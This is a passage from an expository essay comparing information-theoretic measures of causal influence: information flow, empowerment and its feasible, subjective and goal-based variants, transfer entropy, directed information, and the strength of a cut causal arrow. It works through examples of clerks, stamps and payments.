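By symmetry, holding A2 at "refused" gives the same figure. Ay and Polani, who devised both cases, attribute the lower figure to A2, which partly determines whether A1 can control the outcome.

The total flow from A1 is different again. If nobody imposes A2, it still follows the manager, and in the tie-break office a coin toss decides the payment whenever A1 contradicts A2. The first clerk is then in the same position as the clerk whose stamp decided half the payments, so the flow is also 0.189 bits.

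| Measure | Copying office | Tie-break office |
|---|---|---|
| I(A1;O) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| I(A1;O), given A2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flow from A1 to O | 1 bit | 0.189 bits |
| Flow from A1 to O, imposing A2 | 1 bit | 0.311 bits |
| Flow from A2 to O | 0 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Flow from A2 to O, imposing A1 | 0 bits | 0.311 bits |

The clerk whose stamp decided half the payments had a context-dependent empowerment of 0.322 bits. The information flow here is slightly lower, at 0.311 bits, because it weights the inputs equally instead of in the proportions that achieve capacity.

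Ay and Polani use another pair of systems with identical records to criticise transfer entropy, an observational measure for time series.

### A flow depends on what is imposed

In the tie-break office, imposing A2 raises the flow from A1 because the other clerk's copy otherwise acts as noise. The copy sometimes agrees with the outsider's setting and sometimes doesn't, so anyone looking at the payment has to guess which, and holding A2 fixed removes that uncertainty. In the diamond, the noise from A2 completely hides the effect of A1, so imposing A2 raises the flow from zero to 1 bit.

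Imposing a variable lowers the flow if the variable carries part of the signal. Ay and Polani's example is a message with two parts that travel by separate routes. Suppose the manager decides whether to pay a claim and whether to pay by cheque or bank transfer. The two decisions are independent, and the options in each are equally likely. The decision to pay goes straight to the payments office, while the clerk passes on the method. The flow from the manager to the payments office is 2 bits. If someone imposes the clerk's message, the method no longer depends on the manager, and the flow falls to 1 bit.

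In the diamond, fixing A2 lets a full bit through from a source that seemed to contribute nothing. Water doesn't behave like this, because damming one channel of a river can't make water from the same spring arrive by another channel that was dry before.

Ay and Polani suggest using information flow in games to measure how far a player is "responsible" for a cooperative or hostile outcome. But a player's flow can be zero if the others respond as usual and 1 bit if the others' moves are fixed. Both figures are correct, so to judge responsibility we have to decide whether the other players' responses are part of the situation being judged.

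### Inputs that never vary

If the flow from A to O imposing S is positive, some directed path from A to O avoids S. But such a path can exist even when the flow is zero, as when the payments office receives the stamp and ignores it, or when A2 masks the effect of A1 in the diamond.

Zero flow doesn't guarantee causal independence. The 2006 preprint says that it does if every value of the imposed variables has positive probability, but that condition appears to be too weak. Suppose the clerk copies the manager perfectly and the payment follows the stamp, so Z → A → O, and we impose Z. Both values of Z have probability one half, so the preprint's condition holds. But setting Z fixes the stamp, so p(a|do(z)) gives all its weight to one value. The fraction in the formula is then always 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the flow is zero even though the payment depends on the stamp.

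Yet if an outsider sets the stamp to "refused" while holding the command at "approved", the payment stops, so the outcome is not causally independent of the stamp. The formula does not detect this dependence because it gives no weight to the one intervention that would show it.

The repair is to require that every value of A also has positive probability after S is set to any of its values, so p(a|do(s)) > 0. The sum then includes every comparison in the definition of causal independence, and it is zero only if they all agree. The condition matters even when no S is imposed. If a clerk approves everything, the flow from his stamp to the payments is zero, although the payments would follow whichever stamp he used. The counterexample applies to the preprint's wording, and the 2008 journal version may state the condition differently.

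The zero is the error-free case of a more general result. If the clerk copies the command with error probability p and the payment follows the stamp, the flow from A imposing Z is h(p). The flow is 0.469 bits for a clerk who makes a mistake on one file in ten, 0.081 bits for one file in a hundred, and zero for a clerk who makes no mistakes. With the command held fixed, only the clerk's mistakes vary, so the flow is larger for a careless clerk than for a careful one. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) includes information flow among the existing measures of causal strength whose problems it discusses.

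Without imposing Z, the total flow is 1 bit at every error rate, because the stamps are equally common and every payment follows its stamp. It would also be 1 bit for a clerk who ignored the manager and approved half the claims on his own judgement. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that many measures of influence don't distinguish information that a variable inherited from its causes from information that arose at the variable itself. Imposing Z separates the copyist, at 0 bits, from the clerk who uses his own judgement, at 1 bit, but it can't distinguish judgement from noise, because a clerk who stamps at random also gets 1 bit.

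The Andover train is a harder case. Its total flow to crashes is zero, as Niemiro's example showed. The flow is still zero when the Undover train's track is imposed, because the Andover train then always takes the other track, and an input that never varies has no flow. Both flows are zero for a dispatcher who prevents every crash.

### Flow in the undisturbed system

Fifteen years after the preprint, Ay raised a further doubt in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021). Ay writes that because the measure rests on intervention, which perturbs the system, it is unclear how far it describes flows in the undisturbed system. In the tie-break office, for example, the flow of 0.311 bits depends on what would happen if the clerks disagreed, although they never do.

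Ay also points out that the measure has no chain rule. For mutual information, what two inputs together tell about an output is always the sum of what one tells and what the other adds:

$$I(A_1,A_2;O) = I(A_1;O) + I(A_2;O \mid A_1)$$

Flows don't follow this rule. In the diamond, the joint flow from the two clerks to the flag is zero, because the weights for the pair come from the undisturbed system, where their copies always match. But the flow from A1 is 0 and the flow from A2 with A1 imposed is 1 bit, so the two add up to more than the joint flow. In the tie-break office, they are 0.189 and 0.311 bits, which add up to only half of the 1-bit joint flow. These flows therefore can't be used to divide a fixed amount of credit between the clerks.

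Ay's alternative uses the observed frequencies of the inputs instead of intervening on them, and uses the mechanism to determine which differences between inputs matter. If swapping one value of an input for another doesn't change the probabilities of the output, whatever the other inputs are, the measure treats the two values as the same. The payments office ignores the clerk's stamp, so the measure merges "approved" and "refused" into one value, which carries no information, and attributes the full bit to the manager's command. The inputs' shares always add up to the ordinary mutual information between all the inputs and the output.

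This alternative still requires causal knowledge, which can't be learned from the files of a clerk who always copies the manager. But it gives no weight in the final average to combinations of inputs that never occur.

The drawback, which Ay acknowledges, is that the measure jumps suddenly. As soon as payments depend even slightly on the stamp, the two stamps no longer merge, and the measure reverts to ordinary mutual information. In the earlier office where 10% of payments follow the stamp and the clerk copies perfectly, it therefore gives 1 bit, while Ay and Polani's original measure gives 0.007.

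## Which interventions to count: actual, uniform, best and feasible actions

Suppose a clerk refuses every claim, although the payments office would pay any claim he approved. In symbols, the clerk's decision A is always 0, but the office's response O would equal A whatever value A took.

An investigator who wants to measure the clerk's influence has to make two choices that are easy to confuse. She has to pick a channel, either observational or interventional, and an input distribution, which is the weight her calculation gives each of the two stamps. She can set these weights to the proportions in which the clerk uses the stamps or to whichever proportions give the largest result.

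| | Stamps as the clerk uses them | Stamps in the best proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Observational channel | Mutual information: 0 bits | Observational capacity: undefined |
| Interventional channel | Information flow: 0 bits | Empowerment over O: 1 bit |

Both figures in the left column are zero because the payments never vary. The observational capacity is undefined because, to calculate p(o|A=1), the investigator would have to divide by the number of files stamped "approved", which is zero. If she guesses that an approval would lead to payment, she gets 1 bit, and if she guesses that it would change nothing, she gets 0. The records are consistent with both guesses and with any value between 0 and 1 bit.

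The clerk on the bad phone line, whose stamps had no effect, would have zeros in the bottom row instead. Changing the channel removed false credit, whereas with a different input distribution we measure the influence available to an agent rather than the influence it exercises.

Suppose the clerk who refused every claim now approves one in a hundred, chosen at random. Nothing else influences his choice, so the two channels coincide. The left column becomes 0.081 bits and the right column 1 bit. Two investigators could therefore agree on every causal relationship in this office and still report figures that differ by a factor of twelve.

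### Influence exercised

Ay and Polani's information flow weights each stamp by how often the clerk uses it, so it measures how far differences between stamps account for differences between payments. This suits someone who wants to explain why one applicant got her money and her neighbour didn't. It is less suitable for complaints about a clerk who refuses everyone, because his flow is zero even though he is the reason nobody gets paid. These natural weights capture the differences an agent makes between cases, but leave out the effect of a policy it follows in every case.

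Philosophers of biology have debated a similar zero value. Many things in a cell help determine which protein it makes, but biologists tend to single out DNA. One defence is that DNA is a more specific cause than the others, just as a dimmer gives finer control over a lamp than a toggle switch does. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring specificity as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the effect. They showed that this quantity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

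The fruit fly gene DSCAM shows how much specificity depends on that distribution. Cells cut pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and join up the rest, a process called splicing. They can splice this gene in 38,016 ways, each of which can give a different protein. Weber recounts in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that Griffiths and colleagues put the specificity of splicing at log2 38,016 = 15.2 bits. They put that of the DNA at 0 bits because they took every neuron in the fly's brain to have the same DNA, which means that the DNA, like the answer of the clerk who refuses everyone, does not vary.

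Weber points out that the 15.2 bits don't really describe actual variation either, because Griffiths and colleagues lacked data on how common each variant was and treated them all as equally common. If one variant made up 90% of the total and the others shared the rest equally, the figure would be about 2 bits. His more basic objection is that a measure so sensitive to abundance makes it hard to compare causes across populations.

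He thinks counting every physically possible change is no better, because it includes absurd cases, such as a cell whose genetic code changes after every cycle of the machinery that builds proteins. He would count only the changes that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. Point mutations meet both conditions, so the count for DNA includes sequences that no fly in the sample has. The count for splicing gains almost nothing, because splicing enzymes that recognised different signals would probably find none in the existing RNA copy and would not cut it at all.

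Waters, whose work inspired the use of actual variation, required less than Griffiths and colleagues did. On Weber's reading, Waters wants a cause that varies in the population and whose variation explains the variation in the effect. Many of the cause's possible states have to occur, but not all, and those that don't occur can still add to its specificity. On this view, the unused stamps could count for a clerk who regularly uses sixty out of a hundred, but not for a clerk who only ever uses one.

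### Equal weights

An investigator can ignore the clerk's habits by counting every action equally. Effective information, a measure that goes back to work by Tononi in 2001, does this. For a cause with n possible values, it is

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \sum_o p(o \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid do(a))}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} p(o \mid do(a'))}$$

The uniform version is the mutual information over the interventional channel when each value is set equally often. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) gives two examples: a light switch scores 1 bit, and a dial with 256 settings scores 8 bits if it controls a lamp with 256 levels of brightness. The clerk who refuses everyone also gets 1 bit. Hoel argues that equal weights make the result depend only on the causal structure and not on how often each cause occurs, and he compares the procedure to a randomised trial. However,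 capacity also depends only on the table of conditional probabilities, so this argument favours equal weights over natural ones but not over the best ones.

Equal weights have their own problem, because the result depends on how finely the actions are divided. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal weights, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), which suggests that the agent can hardly affect anything. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because maximising the mutual information gives the last action half the weight. The agent can still choose between two outcomes, even though 99 of its actions lead to the same one.

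Merging duplicate actions in advance is harder when actions come in sequences, because different sequences can lead to the same outcome even when the individual actions do not. Jung and colleagues work through a small system in which one state is a trap that the agent can never leave. From another state, the agent's two actions have distinct outcomes, so equal weighting and capacity both give 1 bit for a single step. For five steps there are 32 sequences, most of which end in the trap. The figure with equal weights falls to about 0.2 bits, while the capacity stays at 1 bit.

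The choice of weights also affects a larger dispute over Hoel's claim that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a detailed one, which he calls causal emergence. His simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps at random to one of those seven, and it never leaves the eighth. The detailed description has 0.55 bits of effective information. Grouping the first seven states into one raises this to 1 bit.

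The coarse description scores higher because equal weighting gives the eighth state a weight of one half, compared with one eighth in the detailed description. If the state kept its weight of one eighth, the two descriptions would score the same. With the best weights, the detailed description also scores the full bit. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports gains for many measures of causation and several ways of weighting interventions. It acknowledges, however, that overall effective information shows no gain under the observed weights, which Scott Aaronson had raised as a possible criticism. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) still recommends equal weights, though its revised theory can now detect emergence without them.

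### Influence available

Jung and colleagues choose the best weights partly by elimination. Empowerment leaves out the agent's controller, so there are no natural weights to give the actions, and equal weights understate the agent's real options.

There is also a positive argument for counting options that the agent never uses, as empowerment does. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they value being prepared. For the same reason, an auditor who worries that the clerk might start taking bribes should look at the clerk's capacity of 1 bit rather than his flow of zero.

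The auditor's reasoning depends on the clerk being able to approve a claim. Maximising doesn't remove infeasible actions from the table, so any that are wrongly included will count as available. A clerk who has only a "refused" stamp has zero empowerment, but he produces the same records as a clerk who also has an "approved" stamp and never uses it.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) builds such limits into the calculation. Each action has a cost, and a sequence of actions is feasible if its total cost is within the agent's starting budget. Feasible empowerment is the capacity over the feasible sequences alone. Suppose a clerk handles three claims a day and has enough money to pay one. He could approve or reject the three claims in eight ways, which would give 3 bits, but only four of those ways include at most one approval, so his feasible empowerment is 2 bits. Tsiokos acknowledges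 that checking the starting budget is a simplification. If more money arrived at noon, the rule would exclude sequences that the clerk could carry out.

Some constraints limit how often an agent can take an action. A clerk whose budget covers a tenth of all claims in the long run can approve any particular claim, but he can't approve half of them. His stamps can convey at most h(0.1) = 0.469 bits per claim.

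Tsiokos also tests the measure on a system in which an outside schedule, such as a clock, determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. Someone who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action finds 1 bit of empowerment, when the right answer is zero. Switching to the interventional channel wouldn't reveal this mistake, because setting the clock by hand would change the next state, even though that effect doesn't belong to the agent.

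### What the agent believes it can do

An agent may also have an option without knowing about it. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems. They distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true table of effects, from subjective empowerment, which uses the table the agent believes in. If the clerk thinks nobody reads his stamps, his subjective empowerment is zero, although his objective empowerment is 1 bit. The clerk on the bad phone line has zero objective empowerment, but if he believes his stamps decide the payments, his subjective empowerment is 1 bit.

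Subjective and objective empowerment are equal when an agent's beliefs are accurate, as Wilson and colleagues say, but they can also be equal when those beliefs are badly wrong. Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the clerk's stamps, so that the one he takes for "approved" gets a claim refused. Both values are 1 bit, because each stamp leads to a definite outcome in the real table and in the one he imagines, yet every applicant he tries to help goes unpaid.

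Ideally, the paper would measure true empowerment, meaning what the agent can actually do given its mistakes and preferences, but it says it has no working definition of this. The difficulty is what it calls the free choice assumption, which lets the maximisation range over every distribution of actions. Dropping that assumption gives what the paper calls actual empowerment. In an example borrowed from Polani, a co-author, a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere. In front of an open goal, his wish to score leaves only one option, so his actual empowerment is smaller.

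### Restricting an agent to its own policy

All these proposals fit one formula. Let 𝒫 be the set of input distributions that the investigator allows. With I(A;O) computed over the interventional channel, the measure is:

$$C_{\mathcal{P}} = \max_{p(a)\in\mathcal{P}} I(A;O)$$

If 𝒫 contains every distribution, the result is ordinary empowerment. If it contains only distributions over actions the agent can feasibly take, the result is feasible empowerment. If it contains only the distribution the agent actually uses, there is nothing to maximise, and the result is the information flow. Each further restriction lowers the value or leaves it unchanged. Under the last one, the value measures the influence the agent exercises rather than the influence available to it.

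Wilson and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiment. A simulated agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. At the start it doesn't know which arm is which, so left and right have the same expected results and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different results and its empowerment rises to log2 3 = 1.585 bits. In either arm it is zero. But an agent that strongly prefers cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout, even just after it visits the cue, when it is best able to get what it wants. They therefore used potential empowerment for their main results.

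The objection succeeds if interventions are restricted entirely to the agent's policy. Any agent that knows what it wants and acts on it without randomness would then score zero in every situation, while one that tossed a coin between two different outcomes would score 1 bit. Pooling the situations avoids the zero but creates another problem. Suppose a clerk approves exactly the claims that meet the rules, which is half of them, and his stamps decide the payments. Over all claims his flow is 1 bit. For any given claim his stamp is certain and his flow is zero, as it was for the copyist when someone imposed the manager's command. The investigator would therefore have to choose between measuring each claim separately, which gives zero whenever the clerk has a reason for what he does, and pooling the claims, which gives the same figure whatever his reasons are.

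A partial restriction can avoid the collapse if it separates what an agent can't do from what it doesn't want to do. One way is to vary the agent's preferences instead of its actions and let it pursue each preference with the means and knowledge it has. If the agent in the maze preferred shocks, it would visit the cue and then go to the shock. If the two preferences are equally likely, we can identify the agent's preference from its final observation, which gives 1 bit. The footballer also scores above zero, because he could miss if he wanted to. A clerk who has only one stamp, or doesn't know about the second one in his drawer, gets zero because he uses the same stamp whatever he wants. The clerk with the swapped labels always gets the opposite of what he wants, but he still gets 1 bit because we can identify his preference from the outcome.

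With this method, the difficulty becomes choosing which possible preferences to count. Suppose a clerk would approve a claim only if he didn't mind losing his job. Approval is one of his options only if the list of possible preferences includes not minding, and no formula decides whether his manager's order limits his actions or merely gives him a reason for them. Griffiths and colleagues argued, in a discussion of genes and splicing, that a standard of relevance must be applied equally to all the causes being compared. The same requirement applies here, so a measure that counts decisions the manager would never make should also count approvals the clerk would never give.

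## Other measures of directed influence

Calculating an information flow requires a causal graph, which people who study neurons or share prices seldom have. They usually have two long series of observations and want to know whether one drives the other. Since a cause can't come after its effect, an obvious test is whether the past of one series predicts the future of the other.

### Transfer entropy

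In 2000 Thomas Schreiber proposed transfer entropy for this purpose. It measures how much the past of a series Y helps to predict the next value of a series X, for someone who already knows X's own past:

$$T(Y \to X) = I(Y_1,\dots,Y_t;\,X_{t+1} \mid X_1,\dots,X_t)$$

Conditioning on X's past avoids attributing to Y a pattern that X would have continued anyway. Granger causality, an older idea from econometrics, works in much the same way but measures how much Y's past reduces the error in forecasting X.

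Ay and Polani tested transfer entropy on two systems with identical records. Suppose clerks X and Y each stamp one file a day. A coin toss decides which clerk stamps "approved" on the first day and which stamps "refused". In the copying office, each clerk then repeats the other's stamp from the day before. In the reversing office, each clerk ignores the other and stamps the opposite of his own previous stamp. In both offices, each clerk alternates between the two stamps forever.

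Transfer entropy is zero in both offices, because X's last stamp is enough to predict his next one. Yet in the copying office, changing Y's stamp today would change X's stamp tomorrow. Ay and Polani report an information flow of 1 bit there and zero in the reversing office.

The flow is 1 bit if someone imposes only X's latest stamp, because Y's latest stamp is still as random as a coin toss and X will copy it tomorrow. But the formula in the preprint imposes X's whole history. Once that history is longer than a day, it includes the stamp that Y copied, so imposing it also fixes Y's latest stamp. The formula then gives zero for the copying office too, as it did for the perfect copyist when someone imposed the manager's command.

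These offices are a harsh test for any observational measure, since no amount of data could distinguish them. *Quantifying causal influences* calls the example "somewhat unfair" and adds copying errors, which make the difference visible in the records. Suppose each clerk miscopies with probability ε. The only thing that affects X's next stamp is Y's latest one, and the two share 1 − h(ε) bits. Transfer entropy gives a different figure:

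$$T(Y \to X) = h(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)) - h(\varepsilon)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about X's next stamp given only X's past. Y copied X's previous stamp and X will copy it back, so an error could occur in either copy. If Y's latest stamp is also known, only X's copy can introduce an error.

| Copying error | Transfer entropy | Information shared by Y's stamp and X's next |
|---|---|---|
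| 25% | 0.143 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 10% | 0.211 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 1% | 0.060 bits | 0.919 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

As the copying gets more reliable, Y's influence rises steadily, while transfer entropy rises and then falls back to zero. In a version with continuous quantities instead of stamps, the influence grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but transfer entropy stays below half a bit.

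Lizier and Prokopenko reply that transfer entropy measures what a source adds to a prediction of the target's next state, whereas information flow measures the effect of intervening on the source. In the error-free copying office, Y's files don't help to forecast X's stamps, so a transfer entropy of zero is correct for that purpose. But anyone who wants to change X's stamps needs to know that they respond to Y's.

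I think this defence works, but it means that a transfer entropy of zero is no evidence that Y lacks influence. A positive value isn't evidence of influence either if the two series have a common cause.

### Directed information

James Massey defined directed information in 1990, building on Hans Marko's earlier work on two-way communication. For a sequence of actions and outcomes, in which each outcome comes after the action with the same number, it is

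$$I(A^n \to O^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,O_t \mid O_1,\dots,O_{t-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the information that the actions so far provide about the latest outcome, given all earlier outcomes. Tsur and colleagues show that the sum equals the transfer entropies for each step plus the information that each step's action and outcome share, given all earlier actions and outcomes.

Ordinary mutual information compares the two complete sequences, so it also includes what an outcome reveals about later actions. Massey's conservation law separates the two directions:

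$$I(A^n;O^n) = I(A^n \to O^n) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(O_1,\dots,O_{t-1};\,A_t \mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1})$$

If the actions ignore earlier outcomes, the last sum is zero and directed information equals mutual information. If the actions respond to earlier outcomes, directed information is smaller. In the example where Monday's payment decided Tuesday's stamp and no stamp affected any payment, the two sequences had 1 bit of mutual information. The directed information from stamps to payments was zero, and the whole bit flowed from payments to stamps.

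So directed information removes the false credit that comes from feedback, but not the false credit that comes from a shared controller. Suppose the manager tosses a coin every morning and sends the result to both the clerk and the payments office. The clerk stamps the result, the office pays according to it, and nobody reads the stamp. In symbols, A_t = Z_t and O_t = Z_t, where Z_t is a new toss each day. Today's toss can't be predicted from earlier payments but can be determined from today's stamp, so each day adds 1 bit. After twenty days the directed information is 20 bits, even though an outsider who set all twenty stamps would not change any payment.

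If the manager had instead sent one command to cover all twenty days, the total would be only 1 bit, because after the first day the earlier payments already reveal the command. Conditioning on the past removes the correlation produced by a common cause that stays the same, but not by one that changes every day.

The order of events doesn't help either, because one office may hear from the manager before the other. If the payments office gets each command a day late, today's stamp predicts tomorrow's payment, and transfer entropy from stamps to payments is also 1 bit a day. If the clerk gets it a day late instead, both measures are zero from stamps to payments and 1 bit a day from payments to stamps, though neither affects the other in either case.

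Marko applied his version of the measure to the behaviour of two monkeys. According to Tsur and colleagues, he described a pattern as dictatorial when one animal both generates more information of its own and passes more to the other. But two monkeys that only react to their keeper could produce the same pattern if one reacts slightly sooner.

An investigator who has a record of the manager's commands can condition each term on them. The stamps then add no information about the payments, so the sum is zero. But like ordinary conditional mutual information, the sum is also zero for a perfect copyist whose stamps do determine the payments.

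### Empowerment with feedback

Directed information measures causal influence more reliably when an investigator calculates it from an interventional table instead of from records. Capdepuy (2010) and others have used it to define closed-loop empowerment, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over policies, with the table of responses to each action held fixed.

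Suppose a clerk has "approved" and "refused" stamps in both red and black. Every morning the payments office tosses a coin to pick a colour and announces the result. If a claim is stamped in that colour, the office follows the stamp. Otherwise it decides the claim at random. A clerk who has to choose his stamp the night before gets the right colour half the time, so his empowerment is 0.5 bits for someone who knows the announcement. A clerk who can wait for the announcement always uses the right colour, so his empowerment is 1 bit.

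Mutual information would overstate the clerk's influence. If he waits for the announcement and uses each word equally often, his stamp shares 2 bits with the day's events, because its colour matches the announcement and its word matches the payment. But he didn't influence the announcement. Directed information leaves out the bit shared with the announcement because the announcement came before the stamp.

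The omitted bit measures how much the office's announcement influences the clerk. Abel and colleagues (2025) call this responsiveness plasticity and define it using a generalised form of directed information from an agent's observations to its actions. By Massey's law, the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information. If that total is limited, an agent can't maximise both.

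Closed-loop empowerment still doesn't take into account what an agent wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect it to goals in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their model, a person pursues one of N goals while a robot, which doesn't know the goal, affects what her actions can do. Let G be the goal and ξ the trajectory, meaning the sequence of states that results. They prove that

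$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

Here 𝔈 is the person's closed-loop empowerment, and I(A → ξ) is the directed information that her actual behaviour generates, averaged over the goals she might have. I(A → ξ) can't exceed 𝔈 because 𝔈 is the maximum over a set of policies that includes her behaviour.

Goal revelation, I(G;ξ), is how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens. It is a version of the measure that varies the agent's preferences instead of its actions. It can't exceed the directed information because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. Any gap between the two comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour that the goal doesn't explain, so there is no gap if the goal determines how the agent responds to each situation.

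B is a floor that depends on how often she would attain each goal if she pursued it. Suppose the goals are equally likely and no trajectory satisfies two of them. An observer can guess that her goal was whichever one came about. If she usually gets what she wants, this guess is usually right, so the trajectory must contain information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the error rate into a minimum number of bits. In the simplest case, where she fails with average probability e, it gives

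$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

This holds as long as e is no worse than random guessing, and B is zero for any larger e. If there are two goals and she attains hers 90% of the time, B is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, the true goal revelation is higher, at 0.9 bits, because every failure ends in the same recognisable way, so the observer knows her goal for certain in the other 90% of cases.

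The inequalities hold in only one direction. If someone swaps the two goals' controls, each attempt that used to succeed now brings about the other goal. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the agent's goal as often as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the agent never achieves her goal, and B falls to zero. The clerk whose stamp labels were swapped was in the same position.

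A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any of her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can connect a person's controls either to a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to her goals or to the machinery for four goals that she might have. She has three moves. With the board, each move can flip any one switch or change nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories and a capacity of 9 bits. With the machinery, she can reach any one of the four goals on any of the three moves, or reach none, which gives 13 trajectories and a capacity of 3.70 bits. A robot instructed to maximise her empowerment would connect the board and leave all four goals out of reach.

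Because this example was built to separate the measures, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared them in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were swapped, which should have made the measures more likely to agree. Even so, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments.

### Cutting an arrow

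*Quantifying causal influences* measures the influence of an arrow in the causal graph by how much the system would change if that arrow were broken. It begins with five postulates for a measure of causal strength:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still be consistent with the observed probabilities.
- If the whole graph is A → O, the strength of the arrow is I(A;O).
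- The strength of A → O depends only on how O responds to its direct causes and how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- The strength of A → O is at least the mutual information between A and O given O's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set of arrows within it.

The paper describes its postulates as natural rather than compulsory. It discusses using capacity in the second postulate but uses mutual information instead, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. Like information flow, this measure therefore describes how much influence is exercised rather than how much is available.

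To find the strength of the arrow from A to O, we treat it as a wire that carries A's value to O. We cut the wire and feed O's end random values with the same distribution as A's but independent of everything else in the system. A and anything else that depends on it stay as they were. The paper compares this to a vaccination campaign that gives out the usual number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one.

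The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the intact system and the cut one. Relative entropy takes the probability of each case in the first system, divides it by the probability of the same case in the second, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the cases as they occur in the first. If W stands for O's other direct causes, the strength is

$$C(A \to O) = \sum_{a,w,o} p(a,w,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a,w)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(o \mid a',w)}$$

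For the clerk whose stamps nobody reads, cutting the line from stamp to payment changes nothing, so its strength is zero.

### The counterexample to information flow

The paper's objection to Ay and Polani's measure uses a system much like the diamond. Suppose the manager sends a fair binary command Z to a clerk, whose copy A is wrong with probability ε. A machine then compares A with Z and raises a flag O if they differ, so O = A XOR Z.

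The total flow from A to O is zero, for the same reason as in the diamond. But the copy and the flag have h(ε) bits of mutual information given the command, because the flag goes up exactly when the clerk makes a mistake. A strength of zero therefore violates the first and fourth postulates.

Imposing Z gives a flow of h(ε), which satisfies those two postulates but shrinks to zero as the clerk becomes more accurate. Yet when the clerk is perfect, the machine never raises a flag because of his accuracy. If his line to the machine failed and carried random values, the machine would flag half the files.

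The flow imposing Z also depends on who copies whom. Suppose the clerk makes the decision and the manager copies it with the same error rate. The two values agree as often as before and the machine is the same, but imposing the manager's value no longer affects the clerk's. The flow is then 1 bit instead of h(ε), which violates the third postulate.

Cutting the arrow gives 1 bit in every version. With the wire intact, the copy and the command determine the flag with certainty. With the wire cut, the machine compares the command with a coin toss, so each value of the flag has probability one half. The logarithm is therefore log2(1/0.5) = 1, whatever the error rate and whichever variable copies the other.

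Part of this bit is visible in the records. The paper proves that the strength of an arrow equals the conditional mutual information plus a second term, which measures how cutting the arrow changes the outcome's relation to its other causes. If the clerk makes a mistake on one file in ten, the conditional mutual information is 0.469 bits and the second term is 0.531 bits. If he makes no mistakes, the values are 0 bits and 1 bit.

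The same calculation works for the diamond, where the machine compares the copies of two perfect clerks. The flag's direct causes are A1 and A2, which always match and take each value half the time. With the wires intact, there are two possible cases:

$$(A_1,A_2,O) = (0,0,0)\ \text{or}\ (1,1,0), \quad \text{each with probability } \tfrac12$$

Now cut the wire from the first clerk to the machine. The copies themselves still match, but the machine compares A2 with a coin toss, so the flag goes up on half the files. There are now four cases, each with probability 1/4. The strength is

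$$C(A_1 \to O) = 2 \times \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The total flow from this clerk to the flag was zero because both settings of his copy had the same effect. Niemiro objected that setting it at all made a difference, and cutting the wire measures that difference. Cutting also gives a better answer for the Andover train, which always avoids the other train's track, because it counts the dispatcher's prevention of crashes as influence. Both flows from the train's choice of track to crashes were zero. If that choice were random, half the journeys would end in a crash, so the arrow has a strength of 1 bit.

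Under the third postulate, which the paper calls locality, an arrow's strength doesn't depend on what caused its input, so it can't show whether a subordinate is following orders. Suppose the payment depends only on the stamp, and approvals and refusals are equally common. The arrow from stamp to payment then has a strength of 1 bit whether the clerk copies the manager or uses his own judgement. The paper defends this on the grounds that the arrow's strength should describe what passes from A to O, not what reached A from elsewhere.

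### Several arrows at once

The strengths of separate arrows don't add up to their joint strength. In the diamond, each clerk's wire to the machine has a strength of 1 bit. With both wires cut, the machine compares two independent coin tosses and flags half the files, so the wires' joint strength is also 1 bit.

Each loose end must get its own random values. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer would feed both ends matching values, and the machine would stay silent. The pair of wires would then have zero strength even though each wire alone had a strength of 1 bit, which breaks the fifth postulate.

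The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose three clerks copy the same fair command perfectly and the payments office follows the majority. Cutting any one wire has no effect because the other two copies still agree, so an investigator who tested the wires one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Cutting two leaves the payment matching the command three-quarters of the time, which gives log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Cutting all three gives 1 bit.

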